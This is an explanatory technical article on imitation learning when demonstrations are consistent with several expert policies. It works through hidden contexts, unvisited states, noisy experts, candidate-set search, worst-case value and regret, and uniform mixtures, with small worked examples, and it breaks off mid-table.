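# Choosing a policy when demonstrations leave several expert policies possible

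## How different expert policies can produce the same demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of an expert. People use it when they can perform a task, or recognise a good performance, but cannot easily write down a numerical score for it. Autonomous driving and robot control are standard applications. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) define it as learning from demonstrations in a sequential decision problem without reward feedback, where the learner should do about as well as the expert on a reward function it never observes.

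Learning from demonstrations relies on the expert doing well, so that a faithful copy of the expert does well too. But the demonstrations may fit more than one expert, because two people with opposite habits can produce identical demonstrations. If only one of them was doing the task properly, a learner that has only the demonstrations cannot determine whether it has copied the right one.

### States, policies and value

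The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state could be the corridor it is in and whether it carries a parcel. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, such as turning left or calling the lift. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy could have the robot always press "up" when it is at the lift with a parcel, and a randomised policy could have it press "up" with probability 0.7. A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, such as 1 for handing over the parcel and 0 for everything else.

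Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. The *value* of a policy π under a reward function r is the expected discounted total, and a factor of 1 − γ in front keeps it between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie there:

$$v_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

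A robot that collects a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. A robot that collects that reward only once, ten steps after the start, has value 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.035.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with the same discounting:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\big]$$

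Here pₜ(s,a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t under the policy, counting steps from 0. At γ = 0.9, a robot that spends its first step at the lift and every later step in the mail room has occupancy 0.1 at the lift and 0.9 in the mail room. A policy's value is then the average of the rewards weighted by occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function of this kind.

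*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) studies the strict form of the imitation problem, in which the learner has a sample of the expert's trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no reward signal. The delivery robot would have a week of footage of a human porter and no score for its own deliveries. The paper also uses an older result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing the occupancy of a state and action by the total occupancy of that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there, at least in the states that the policy visits. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore does what the expert does in every state the expert visits. Two different policies can produce the same records only if the records leave something out.

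### The three-state example

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies demonstrations that omit the *context*, a feature of the situation that stays fixed through an episode and can affect both rewards and transitions. In the paper's simulated care tasks, for example, the context includes the patient's size, impairment and preferences. The expert saw the context and acted on it, but the records omit it, perhaps for privacy reasons or because nobody wrote down everything the expert knew. The learner does see the context when it acts.

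Their smallest example has three states, A, B and C. Every episode starts in A, and the agent moves to either B or C and stays there. There are two equally likely contexts, x₁ and x₂. The reward is in B in x₁ and in C in x₂, so the expert goes to B in x₁ and to C in x₂. The opposite policy goes to C in x₁ and to B in x₂.

With γ = 0.9, the agent's first step, spent in A, has weight 0.1, and all later steps, spent in its destination, have a combined weight of 0.9. We assume that both policies keep repeating the same action at the destination, since no action there makes any difference.

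| State and action | Expert in x₁ | Expert in x₂ | Expert, average | Opposite in x₁ | Opposite in x₂ | Opposite, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, go to B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| In A, go to C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| In B, stay | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| In C, stay | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

The columns for the separate contexts differ completely, but the averages are the same, and records without the context contain only the averages. The example does not contradict the one-policy-per-occupancy result, because that result applies when the context is part of the state. Leaving the context out adds together rows that must stay separate for the result to hold.

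Suppose the right destination pays 1 for every step spent there. The expert's value is 0.9 in either context, which is the most any policy can get, because the first step in A pays nothing. The opposite policy is always in the wrong place and has value 0. Measured as a share of the maximum, one policy earns 1 and the other earns nothing. (If only the arrival paid, the maximum would be 0.09 and the shares would be the same.)

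More recordings do not help distinguish the expert's policy from the opposite one, because under both policies half of the episodes end in B and half in C. Knowing how the environment works does not help either. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that the opposite policy is optimal for the reversed reward function, 1 − r, and that the data do not rule out that reward function. Of the four deterministic rules for choosing at A, the demonstrations rule out only "always B" and "always C", which would each lead to the same destination in every episode. The remaining two are the perfect policy and the worst possible one.

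This ambiguity depends on the two contexts being equally likely. If x₁ instead has probability 0.7, the expert ends in B in 70% of episodes and the opposite policy does so in 30%, so a learner given this probability can tell them apart by counting. But the learner must be given the probability that held while the expert was being recorded. Contexts may occur at different rates in the demonstrations and in use, which is called a context shift. If the learner must allow for an arbitrary shift, a recording in which 70% of episodes end in B fits the expert with x₁ at 0.7 and the opposite policy with x₁ at 0.3 equally well, so the ambiguity remains at any split.

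### Other sources of the same ambiguity

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) note in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that standard imitation methods assume the expert and imitator observe the same variables, which is rarely true in realistic systems because experts often have extra sensors or background knowledge. In one of their simulated tasks, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The expert senses the true orientation of the robot's body, but the imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so the expert appears to be turning by the compass. When the wind changes, the imitator walks into walls, and the methods that ignored the hidden variables had success rates near zero. The researchers added the wind themselves, so the experiment shows how badly imitation can fail but doesn't measure how often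 this happens.

Context may be missing only from the data or also from what the learner observes when it acts, and the difference matters a great deal. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, treat the second, harder case. Drones film cars on a highway and record speeds and positions, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver watches. In a version with binary variables, the right acceleration depends on both the visible position and the light, and the light is on half the time whatever the position. The human gets an average reward of 1. A learner that perfectly reproduces the human's observed behaviour at each position chooses at random and averages 0.5. No rule based on position alone does better in this example, so the loss comes from the missing sensor. In the three-state example, the learner sees the context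 and could get the full reward if it knew which of two rules to follow.

A more familiar ambiguity comes from states that the demonstrations never visit. Rajaraman and colleagues define the set of all deterministic policies that copy the expert in visited states and take any action elsewhere. They observe that every policy in this set is equally likely given the data, because the probability of a trajectory does not depend on what the expert would have done in states the trajectory never reached. With four actions, just ten unvisited states leave 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million. Unlike in the three-state example, more demonstrations shrink the set.

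Several reward functions can also explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer the reward from the expert's actions, as inverse reinforcement learning tries to do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, they generate identically distributed data, and no estimator can tell them apart from that data alone. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour. The remaining ambiguity depends on how the expert is assumed to choose actions. The lecture note assumes an expert who takes better actions more often but not always. Under that assumption, the zero reward predicts purely random behaviour, which most data refute, and the remaining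 rewards differ from one another only by a term that depends on the state. The ambiguity does not hurt a learner that simply copies the expert while conditions stay the same, but it matters when the learner must act in situations the demonstrations do not cover. For example, a driver who always takes the motorway may care about speed or may dislike traffic lights, and these motives lead to different choices of road when the motorway is closed.

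The last source of ambiguity is noise in the expert's actions. Suppose the records show ten visits to the same junction, with nine left turns and one right. The expert may always intend to turn left and have slipped once, or may deliberately turn right one time in ten. Some of this noise comes from variables hidden from the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates those that the expert can see, called privileged information, from those that the expert cannot see either, which contaminate the demonstrations and create misleading correlations. Only the privileged variables can guide the expert's choices, but both kinds can leave the learner with several policies that fit the demonstrations.

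### The decision problem

In each case, the learner is left with a *candidate set*, all the expert policies that the demonstrations cannot rule out. At least one is a *correct candidate*, optimal for the true reward. The learner must deploy one policy, but it gets no reward feedback, so it cannot find out which candidates are correct by trying them.

The assumption that at least one candidate is correct requires that the demonstrator was optimal for the true reward and that the learner did not rule out the demonstrator's policy by mistake. Demonstrators are often decent but not optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies imperfect demonstrators and finds that the reward remains ambiguous. It addresses this with outside knowledge, such as a baseline policy that everyone agrees is much worse than the demonstrators. Preferring rewards under which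 the demonstrators do much better than the baseline rules out the zero reward, but many other rewards can remain.

The deployed policy does not have to be one of the candidates. It can draw a candidate at random, as the uniform mixture does, or it can come from optimising against the worst case and resemble none of them. Randomising can itself improve the guaranteed return. In a two-action problem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the guaranteed return is proportional to the smaller of the two action probabilities, so choosing each action half the time gives the best guarantee.

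To compare such policies, the learner needs to say which reward functions it considers possible. Call this set the *reward class*, 𝓡. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the two standard yardsticks over a set of this kind. The *worst-case value* of a policy is the lowest value it has under any reward function in the class:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} v_r(\pi)$$

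The *worst-case regret* of a policy is the most it can lose, under any reward function in the class, against the policy that would have been best for that same reward function:

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big[\max_{\pi'} v_r(\pi') - v_r(\pi)\Big]$$

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same notion of regret for a finite list of possible decision problems, which may differ in their transitions and starting states as well as their rewards.

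In the three-state example, suppose the class contains the true reward function and the one that swaps the two destinations. As a share of the maximum, following the expert's rule earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the swapped one, so its worst-case value is 0 and its worst-case regret is 1. The opposite policy has the same worst-case value and regret. Committing to either policy therefore guarantees nothing by either measure, even though one of them is optimal under the true reward.

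Value and regret can lead to different judgments of a policy when the best attainable value is lower under some reward functions than others. If the best attainable value under one reward function is 0.2, a policy that earns 0.1 under it has a low value but a regret of only 0.1.

A careless choice of reward class also affects worst-case value and worst-case regret differently. If the class includes the zero reward and all other rewards are non-negative, every policy has a worst-case value of exactly 0, so worst-case value can't rank the policies. Worst-case regret is unaffected, because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward. Worst-case regret breaks down when rewards can grow without limit, because multiplying a reward function by a thousand multiplies every loss under it by a thousand. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*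 (2025) constructs cases in which every available policy has infinite worst-case regret for this reason, and restricts the rewards to a bounded set to avoid the problem. Tennenholtz and colleagues keep all rewards between 0 and 1, which is enough to prevent it.

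## Working out which expert policies remain possible

A learner needs a test to decide which expert policies could have produced the demonstrations. The right test depends on whether the demonstrations are ambiguous because they omit the context, never reach some states, or contain mistakes by the expert. With the wrong test, the learner may reject every policy or keep a single policy that isn't the expert's.

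### When the records omit the context

Tennenholtz and colleagues define the candidate set for demonstrations without the context. Their learner sees the context when it acts and can practise in the environment without reward, so it can work out the occupancy measure of any policy in each context. It averages these occupancy measures over the contexts, giving common contexts more weight, and keeps every deterministic policy whose average equals the one in the data:

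$$\Upsilon=\Big\{\pi \text{ deterministic}:\ \sum_x p(x)\,d^{\pi}(s,a\mid x)=d_{\text{data}}(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\Big\}$$

Here p(x) is how often context x occurs in use, and d^π(s,a|x) is the occupancy measure of the policy π in that context. Suppose for now that each context is as common in use as in the demonstrations. Then a deterministic expert always belongs to its own candidate set.

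Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that for any other member of the set, there is a reward function under which that member is optimal and the expert's policy is not. They construct a function that gives a reward of 1 when an action matches what the chosen member would do in that state and context, and 0 otherwise. The chosen member receives 1 at every step, so its value is 1, the highest possible, and a policy that ever acts differently has a lower value. The learner never observes the true reward, so it can't exclude this reward function or the policy that is optimal under it. A learner that knew something about the reward could exclude more policies. In the three-state example, knowing that B is rewarded in x₁ would be enough to reject the opposite policy.

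The proof doesn't account for policies that differ only in states they never reach. In the three-state example, the expert never reaches C in x₁ or B in x₂, so its choices there make no difference. With two actions available, four policies share the expert's behaviour and four share the opposite behaviour. The set therefore has eight members but only two behaviours, and the agreement reward can't distinguish members that behave alike. The theorem holds if "different" means different in a state that the policy reaches. A learner meant to give every candidate equal weight should also count behaviours rather than policies, because otherwise a behaviour shared by more policies gets more weight.

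Keeping only deterministic policies can leave the learner with none when the expert randomises. Suppose the two contexts are equally likely and the expert goes to B with probability 0.7 in both. Then 70% of the recorded episodes end in B, but a deterministic policy can only produce 0%, 50% or 100%, so no policy passes the test. The learner can at least tell from the empty set that one of its assumptions is wrong.

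Occupancy measures also don't record which events occurred in the same episode, which can make the set of possible policies larger than necessary. Suppose that B and C both lead to a state D, where the agent must choose between E and F. The expert goes through B to E in context x₁ and through C to F in x₂. Another policy goes through B to F in x₁ and through C to E in x₂. If the contexts are equally likely, B, C, E and F each appear in half of the episodes under both policies, and at the same step, so the occupancy measures are equal. But the learner can tell the two policies apart from the recordings, because every recorded episode that passes through B ends in E. In this example, matching occupancy measures leaves four possible behaviours, while comparing whole episodes leaves two. Tennenholtz and colleagues' conclusion that the learner can't rule out any policy in their set is correct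 for a learner that has only the averages, but their dataset consists of whole trajectories.

### Finding the members one at a time

In larger problems the learner needs a way to search for the members. The algorithm by Tennenholtz and colleagues keeps a list of the policies found so far, and in each round looks for the deterministic policy with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=D(\pi,\text{data})-\lambda\,\min_i D(\pi,\pi_i)$$

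D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two occupancy measures. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The distance from the data uses averages over contexts. The distance from each policy πᵢ on the list keeps the contexts separate, because members of the set differ only in what they do in particular contexts. λ is small and positive, so the search primarily selects for matching the data and, among policies that match, for being unlike those already on the list. The search stops when the best-scoring policy is already on the list.

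The table shows the scores in the three-state example with equally likely contexts, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. In round 1, the list is empty and the expert's rule ties with the opposite rule. We suppose the search picks the opposite rule.

| Rule at A | Distance from data | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Opposite rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
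| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In round 2, the search selects the expert's rule because it matches the data and is as far as possible from the opposite rule. In round 3, the two rules on the list have the lowest score, so the search ends.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the search finds a new member of the candidate set in every round until it has them all, provided the set is finite, the context frequencies have not shifted and λ is below a threshold. The threshold is the smallest distance from the data among policies outside the set, divided by the largest distance between a policy outside the set and a member. In the example this is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1. Below the threshold, the bonus for being different can't make up for a mismatch with the data. So policies outside the set always score above 0, while members not yet on the list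 score below 0 from round 2 onwards.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice. The learner can't compute the threshold without knowing which policies belong to the set. Each round also requires an exact minimum over all deterministic policies, but the practical version approximates it with samples and gradient steps. Even an exact search can take far too long, because the number of rounds grows with the number of policies in the set. Suppose there are ten equally likely contexts and ten destinations, and the expert goes to a different destination in each context. Every one-to-one assignment of contexts to destinations fits the data, so the search would need 10! rounds, or about 3.6 million.

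### When the demonstrations never reach some states

If the records include everything the expert saw and the expert is deterministic, the learner does not need a search. The candidate set of Rajaraman and colleagues contains every deterministic policy that agrees with every recorded state and action:

$$\Pi(D)=\{\pi \text{ deterministic}:\ \pi(s)=a \text{ for every recorded pair } (s,a)\}$$

Each previously unvisited state that a new demonstration reaches divides the number of possible expert policies by the number of actions. With four actions and ten unvisited states, a demonstration that reaches three of those states reduces the number of possible policies from 1,048,576 to 16,384.

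This test requires perfectly consistent records. At the junction with nine recorded left turns and one right turn, no deterministic policy agrees with all ten records, so a single mistake by the expert leaves the set of possible policies empty. A hidden context has the same effect. In the three-state example, the records show both actions in state A, so a learner that ignored the context would conclude that no deterministic expert could have produced them.

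The occupancy test for hidden contexts has a similar problem with finite data. If the contexts are equally likely, 507 of 1,000 recorded episodes might end in B. No deterministic rule produces exactly 50.7%, so the learner has to accept near matches. The standard error for 1,000 episodes is about 1.6 percentage points, so a margin of five points would almost always keep both the expert's rule and the opposite rule while excluding "always B" and "always C".

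### When the expert's actions are noisy

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that wants to do as well as a clean expert but sees only a noisy version of it. At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

$$\pi^*_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu$$

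They give an example with one state and one decision in which two different clean experts produce the same data. The first expert always takes the right action, but the noise level is 0.4 and the noise always picks a wrong action, so the right action appears in 60% of the records. The second expert takes the right action with probability 0.75 and otherwise draws from the same noise distribution. With a noise level of 0.2, the right action appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the records. If the right action has reward 1 and wrong actions have reward 0, the first expert has value 1 and the second has value 0.75.

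For every noise level from 0 to 0.4, some expert fits these records, so there are infinitely many candidates, from one that is right 60% of the time to one that is always right. With more records, the learner could estimate the 60% more precisely but still couldn't tell how much of the error is noise. Knowing the noise distribution doesn't help either, because it is the same for all of these candidates. To identify the expert, the learner would also have to know the noise level, so that it could subtract the noise from the data.

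Without that knowledge, the learner needs assumptions about the expert and the noise. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean expert is deterministic, the noise level is at most α, and the noise gives no single action a probability above ρ. The expert's action then appears with probability at least 1 − α, and any other action with probability at most αρ. If α(1 + ρ) is below 1, the expert's action is always the most common one. With α = 0.4, this holds for any noise distribution. With α = 0.6 and ρ = 1, the expert's action may not be the most common, because records with 60% left turns and 40% right turns could come from an expert who always turns right and noise that always turns left.

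Assuming that the expert is deterministic makes the learner treat the single right turn at the junction as a slip, even if the expert made it on purpose.

Noisy recordings are much less informative when tasks are long. Sriraman and colleagues show that, even when the learner knows the noise exactly, the number of recordings it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+1), where η is the noise level and H is the number of steps. At a noise level of 0.2, this factor is about 12 for a task of ten steps and about 88,000 for a task of fifty steps. One slip can take the expert away from the states where the candidate policies differ, and most long recordings contain at least one. A learner with a realistic amount of data may therefore be unable to exclude candidates that it could exclude in principle.

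### When the reward barely depends on the context

A large candidate set isn't always a problem. Every policy in the set is optimal if the hidden contexts all have the same reward and their frequencies have not shifted. A policy's value then depends only on its occupancy measure averaged over contexts, which every policy in the set shares with the expert.

Tennenholtz and colleagues extend this to rewards that depend slightly on the context. Suppose some context-free reward function is within ε of the true reward for every state, action and context. Replacing the true reward with it changes any policy's value by at most ε. The expert and every other candidate have equal values under the context-free reward, so a candidate can be worse than the expert by at most 2ε under the true reward.

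In the three-state example, suppose the reward per step is 0.55 at the right destination and 0.45 at the wrong one. A context-free reward of 0.5 at both destinations is within 0.05 of the true reward, so ε is 0.05 and the bound on the loss is 0.1. The expert's value is 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.495, and the opposite policy's value is 0.405, so choosing the opposite policy loses 0.09. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative because all values lie between 0 and 1.

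### When context frequencies may have shifted

Suppose now that x₁ has frequency 0.7 in use and that 70% of the recorded episodes end in B. The table compares the four rules for choosing at A.

| Rule at A | Episodes ending in B when x₁ has frequency 0.7 | Frequency of x₁ at which the rule fits the data | Share of the maximum value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule | 70% | 0.7 | 1 |
| Opposite rule | 30% | 0.3 | 0 |
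| Always B | 100% | none | 0.7 |
| Always C | 0% | none | 0.3 |

As before, a learner that knows there was no shift keeps only the expert's rule, while one that must allow for any shift must also keep the opposite rule. The second learner can still exclude the other two rules, but these have middling values, so the best and worst rules both remain.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the context does not affect the transitions and that there are at least as many contexts as actions. Under these assumptions, two policies can produce the same data, each with its own context frequencies, and each is optimal under a reward function for which the other is the worst possible policy. To construct the first policy, they pair each action with its own context. They get the second by shifting every pairing by one. They choose the context frequencies for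 each policy so that its actions appear as often as in the data.

The theorem shows that such a pair exists, so without further information about the reward or the shift, imitation is not guaranteed in general to avoid catastrophe. Transitions that do depend on the context can help, because a recording can then reveal which context it came from. If the door to C jams only in x₁, a recording with a jammed door must come from x₁.

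Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the effect of a shift in the distribution of users in a simulated recommender system that repeatedly offers a user a slate of ten documents. The context consists of twenty features, such as the user's interests. An optimal policy that saw all of them produced 100 expert trajectories, but the records omitted the features. In the expert data, the average value rose from about 0.27 for the first feature to about 0.71 for the last. The researchers then varied the users that the imitator met in use, with a shift strength from 0 to 1. At 0, the users had the same distribution as in the expert data, and at 1, the order of the features was reversed.

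Without a shift, the imitator reached the optimal score. Its score fell as the shift grew, and at full strength it learned a catastrophic policy. The imitator's own performance estimate still indicated an optimal policy, so a good match with the data doesn't rule out this failure. The uneven features may explain the good result without a shift, since they can help identify the expert in the same way as the 70/30 split. The researchers chose the distributions to test severe shifts and note that these shifts may not be realistic, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a typical shift would do.

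Tennenholtz and colleagues also claim that when the reward does not depend on the context, every candidate remains optimal under a shift, as long as every context in use also occurred in the demonstrations. This is not true in general. One counterexample has three contexts. In x₁ and x₂, action *a* leads to a rewarded state and action *b* leads to a dead end. In x₃, both actions lead to a dead end. The expert plays *a* in x₁ and x₂ and *b* in x₃.

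| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the demonstrations | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% with the expert's policy |
| Frequency in use | 50% | 40% | 10% | 90% with the expert's policy |

When used, a policy that plays *a* only in x₁ succeeds in 50% of episodes and takes each action half the time, which matches the data exactly. The expert's policy would succeed in 90% of episodes, so it does not match the data. The candidate set therefore contains only the worse behaviour, and a learner that trusted it would think it had identified the expert's policy.

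The proof goes wrong where it compares values under different context frequencies. It correctly shows that a candidate earns as much in use as the expert earned in the demonstrations, which is 50% here. The error is in taking this value as the most that any policy can earn in use. The proof of the 2ε bound has the same gap when there is a shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, and in the abstract there they also claim possibility results for arbitrary shifts.

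The claim does hold if the expert does equally well in every context, because the shift then leaves the expert's value unchanged. This may explain the result of their other imitation experiment, in which an agent moves through four rooms on a 15 × 15 grid, earning 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for reaching a mine. The positions of the goal, mine and walls vary between episodes. The expert saw all of them, but the records omitted the walls. The researchers trained one imitator with the usual distribution of walls and another with a shifted one, and both performed about equally well over five runs. The walls affect only how the agent can move, so the reward does not depend on the part of the context that shifted. An expert that can reach the goal in nearly every layout does about equally well in all of them. The experiment therefore does not test cases like the three-context example, where some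 contexts make success impossible.

### Allowing for a limited shift

A learner may know that the context frequencies changed only a little. Tennenholtz and colleagues limit the shift with a number Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of any context can differ between the demonstrations and use. Γ = 1 means no shift. If a context has probability 0.7 in the demonstrations and 0.5 in use, its odds fall from 7:3 to 1:1, so Γ must be at least 2.33.

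To allow for such a shift, they keep every deterministic policy whose averaged occupancy measure differs from the data by less than a tolerance δ for every state and action. They prove that the expert's policy always stays in the set when δ = Γ − 1. Their search algorithm implements the tolerance by adding random noise between 0 and δ to the data in each round, and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

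This tolerance is often too large. Occupancies lie between 0 and 1, so once Γ exceeds 2, the tolerance exceeds 1 and the test excludes nothing. The change from 70/30 to 50/50 is already beyond this limit. Smaller shifts can also make the test too weak. Suppose x₁ has frequency 0.7 in use and γ is 0.9. If 65% of the recorded episodes end in B, Γ is about 1.26, the tolerance is about 0.26, and only the expert's rule passes. If 60% end in B, Γ is about 1.56, the tolerance is about 0.56, and all four rules pass, including "always C".

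A more direct test keeps a policy only if it would reproduce the data under some permitted context frequencies. When Γ is 1.56, the frequency of x₁ in the demonstrations must lie between 0.6 and about 0.78. The opposite rule would then send at most 40% of episodes to B, but 60% go to B in the data, so the learner can exclude it. "Always B" and "always C" fail at any frequency. Only the expert's rule remains, and the opposite rule becomes possible again only when Γ reaches 3.5. This test is easy with two contexts, but with many, the learner has to search over their frequencies for every policy it considers.

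The learner may also be able to recover the missing context from the recorded trajectories. Suppose two contexts are equally likely in use, Γ is 1.5, and a trajectory identifies its context with probability 0.875 in use. Tennenholtz and colleagues' bound then guarantees that the same trajectory identifies its context with probability at least 0.7 in the demonstrations. While practising, the learner can check how well trajectories identify contexts without any reward, but it would have to do this for every policy within the tolerance because it does not know which one the expert followed.

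Choosing a tolerance means weighing the risk of a set that is too large against the risk of one that is too small. A set that is too large contains the expert's policy but also worse ones. In the last example, picking at random from all four rules earns half the maximum on average, while picking from the set that contains only the expert's rule earns the maximum. A set that is too small may exclude the expert's policy, as in the three-context example, and then any guarantee that assumes a correct candidate no longer applies. The learner would notice this error if the set were empty, but it cannot tell a set with one wrong policy from a set with one correct policy.

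## Acting on a uniform mixture of the candidates

A learner that can't tell which of its candidates is correct can use the uniform mixture, which picks one candidate with equal probability at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. In the three-state example, the learner would toss a coin between the expert's rule and the opposite rule, and would reach the rewarded state in half of its episodes. It would earn half the maximum under both the true reward and the reward that swaps the two destinations, whereas always following either rule would earn nothing under one of those rewards.

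### Two ways to run the mixture

The learner can run the mixture exactly as defined, by drawing a candidate and remembering during the episode which one it drew. Tennenholtz and colleagues also give a policy that needs no memory, which they call the mean policy. For N candidates π₁ to π_N it is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s,x)=\sum_i w_i(s,x)\,\pi_i(a\mid s,x),\qquad w_i(s,x)=\frac{d^{\pi_i}(s\mid x)}{\sum_j d^{\pi_j}(s\mid x)}$$

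Here d(s|x) is the occupancy of state s in context x, summed over actions. In each state, the mean policy weights each candidate's action probabilities in proportion to how often that candidate reaches the state, so a candidate that never reaches it has no weight there. If no candidate reaches the state, the weights are undefined and the learner may do anything, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out for occupancy measures in general. The weights don't depend on how often each context occurs, so the mean policy stays the same when those frequencies shift.

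To see why the mean policy is equivalent to drawing a candidate, fix a context and consider how an agent comes to be in a state. Either the episode starts there, or the agent came from some state one step earlier. For any policy this gives

$$d(s')=(1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{start}}(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

where P gives the transition probabilities. Every candidate's occupancy measure satisfies this equation. The equation is linear, so the average of the candidates' occupancy measures, d̄, satisfies it too. By the definition of the mean policy, d̄(s,a) equals d̄(s) times the probability that the mean policy takes action a in s. Substituting this leaves an equation in which only d̄(s) is unknown, and the mean policy's own state occupancy satisfies the same equation. There is only one solution: if there were two, the total difference between them would be at most γ times itself,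 so it would have to be zero. The mean policy therefore has occupancy measure d̄, and so does a learner that draws a candidate for each episode.

Tennenholtz and colleagues use this equivalence without proving it. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a much more general version, in which any policy, including one that remembers the past or draws from a list at the start of each episode, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the result to work by Borkar from 1988.

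The two ways of running the mixture still produce different episodes. In the earlier example, B and C both lead to D, where the agent chooses between E and F. In context x₁, one of the two candidates that fit whole episodes goes through B to E, and the other goes through C to F. A learner that draws a candidate follows one of these routes. The mean policy chooses E or F with equal probability at D, whether it came from B or C, so half of its episodes follow routes that neither candidate takes in x₁.

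Suppose B and E each give a reward of 1 and rewards are not discounted. A learner that draws a candidate for each episode earns 2 in half of its episodes and 0 in the others. The mean policy earns 2 in a quarter of its episodes, 1 in half and 0 in a quarter. Both average 1, but the mean policy's results vary less. The averages can differ if the reward depends on the route. If the only reward is 1 for reaching E through B, drawing a candidate earns 0.5 on average and the mean policy earns 0.25. If the reward may depend on the route in this way, the learner should draw a candidate and follow it for the whole episode.

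### The exact value and the published bound

Since the mixture's occupancy measure is the average of the candidates' occupancy measures, its value is the average of their values:

$$v_r(\bar\pi)=\sum_{s,a,x}\bar d(s,a,x)\,r(s,a,x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N v_r(\pi_i)$$

Here the occupancies include the frequency of each context. The equation holds for every reward function that depends on the state, action and context.

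The bound by Tennenholtz and colleagues follows directly. Let α be the share of candidates that are correct. Each correct candidate has the optimal value v*, and every other candidate has at least the value of the worst one. Therefore

$$v_r(\bar\pi)\;\ge\;\alpha\,v^*+(1-\alpha)\,\min_i v_r(\pi_i)$$

They call acting uniformly "robust to the ambiguity set" because it is better than the worst policy in the set. This is a weak sense of "robust". An average is never below its smallest value, so randomising over the candidates with any probabilities would do at least as well as the worst candidate. A robust policy more often means one that makes the worst case as good as possible, and the uniform mixture need not do that.

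The learner can't calculate the bound, because α, v* and the worst candidate's value all depend on the unseen reward, but it can count its candidates. If at least one of N candidates is correct, α is at least 1/N. If rewards are also never negative, the worst candidate's value is at least 0, so the mixture's value is at least v*/N, which is half the optimal value when there are two candidates. If no candidate is correct, α is 0 and the bound guarantees only the worst candidate's value.

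### How loose the bound can be

The bound is exact when all incorrect candidates are equally bad, as in the three-state example, but it can be far too low when some of them are partly right.

Suppose each episode has a single decision, with k equally likely contexts and k actions. Each context has a different correct action, which earns a reward of 1, and the expert always chooses it. As in the earlier example with ten destinations, every one-to-one assignment of contexts to actions fits the demonstrations, so there are k! candidates, and only one is correct. For k = 4, the 24 candidates are as follows.

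| Contexts in which the candidate is right | Number of candidates | Value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 |

No candidate is right in exactly three contexts, because the only action left for the fourth would also be right.

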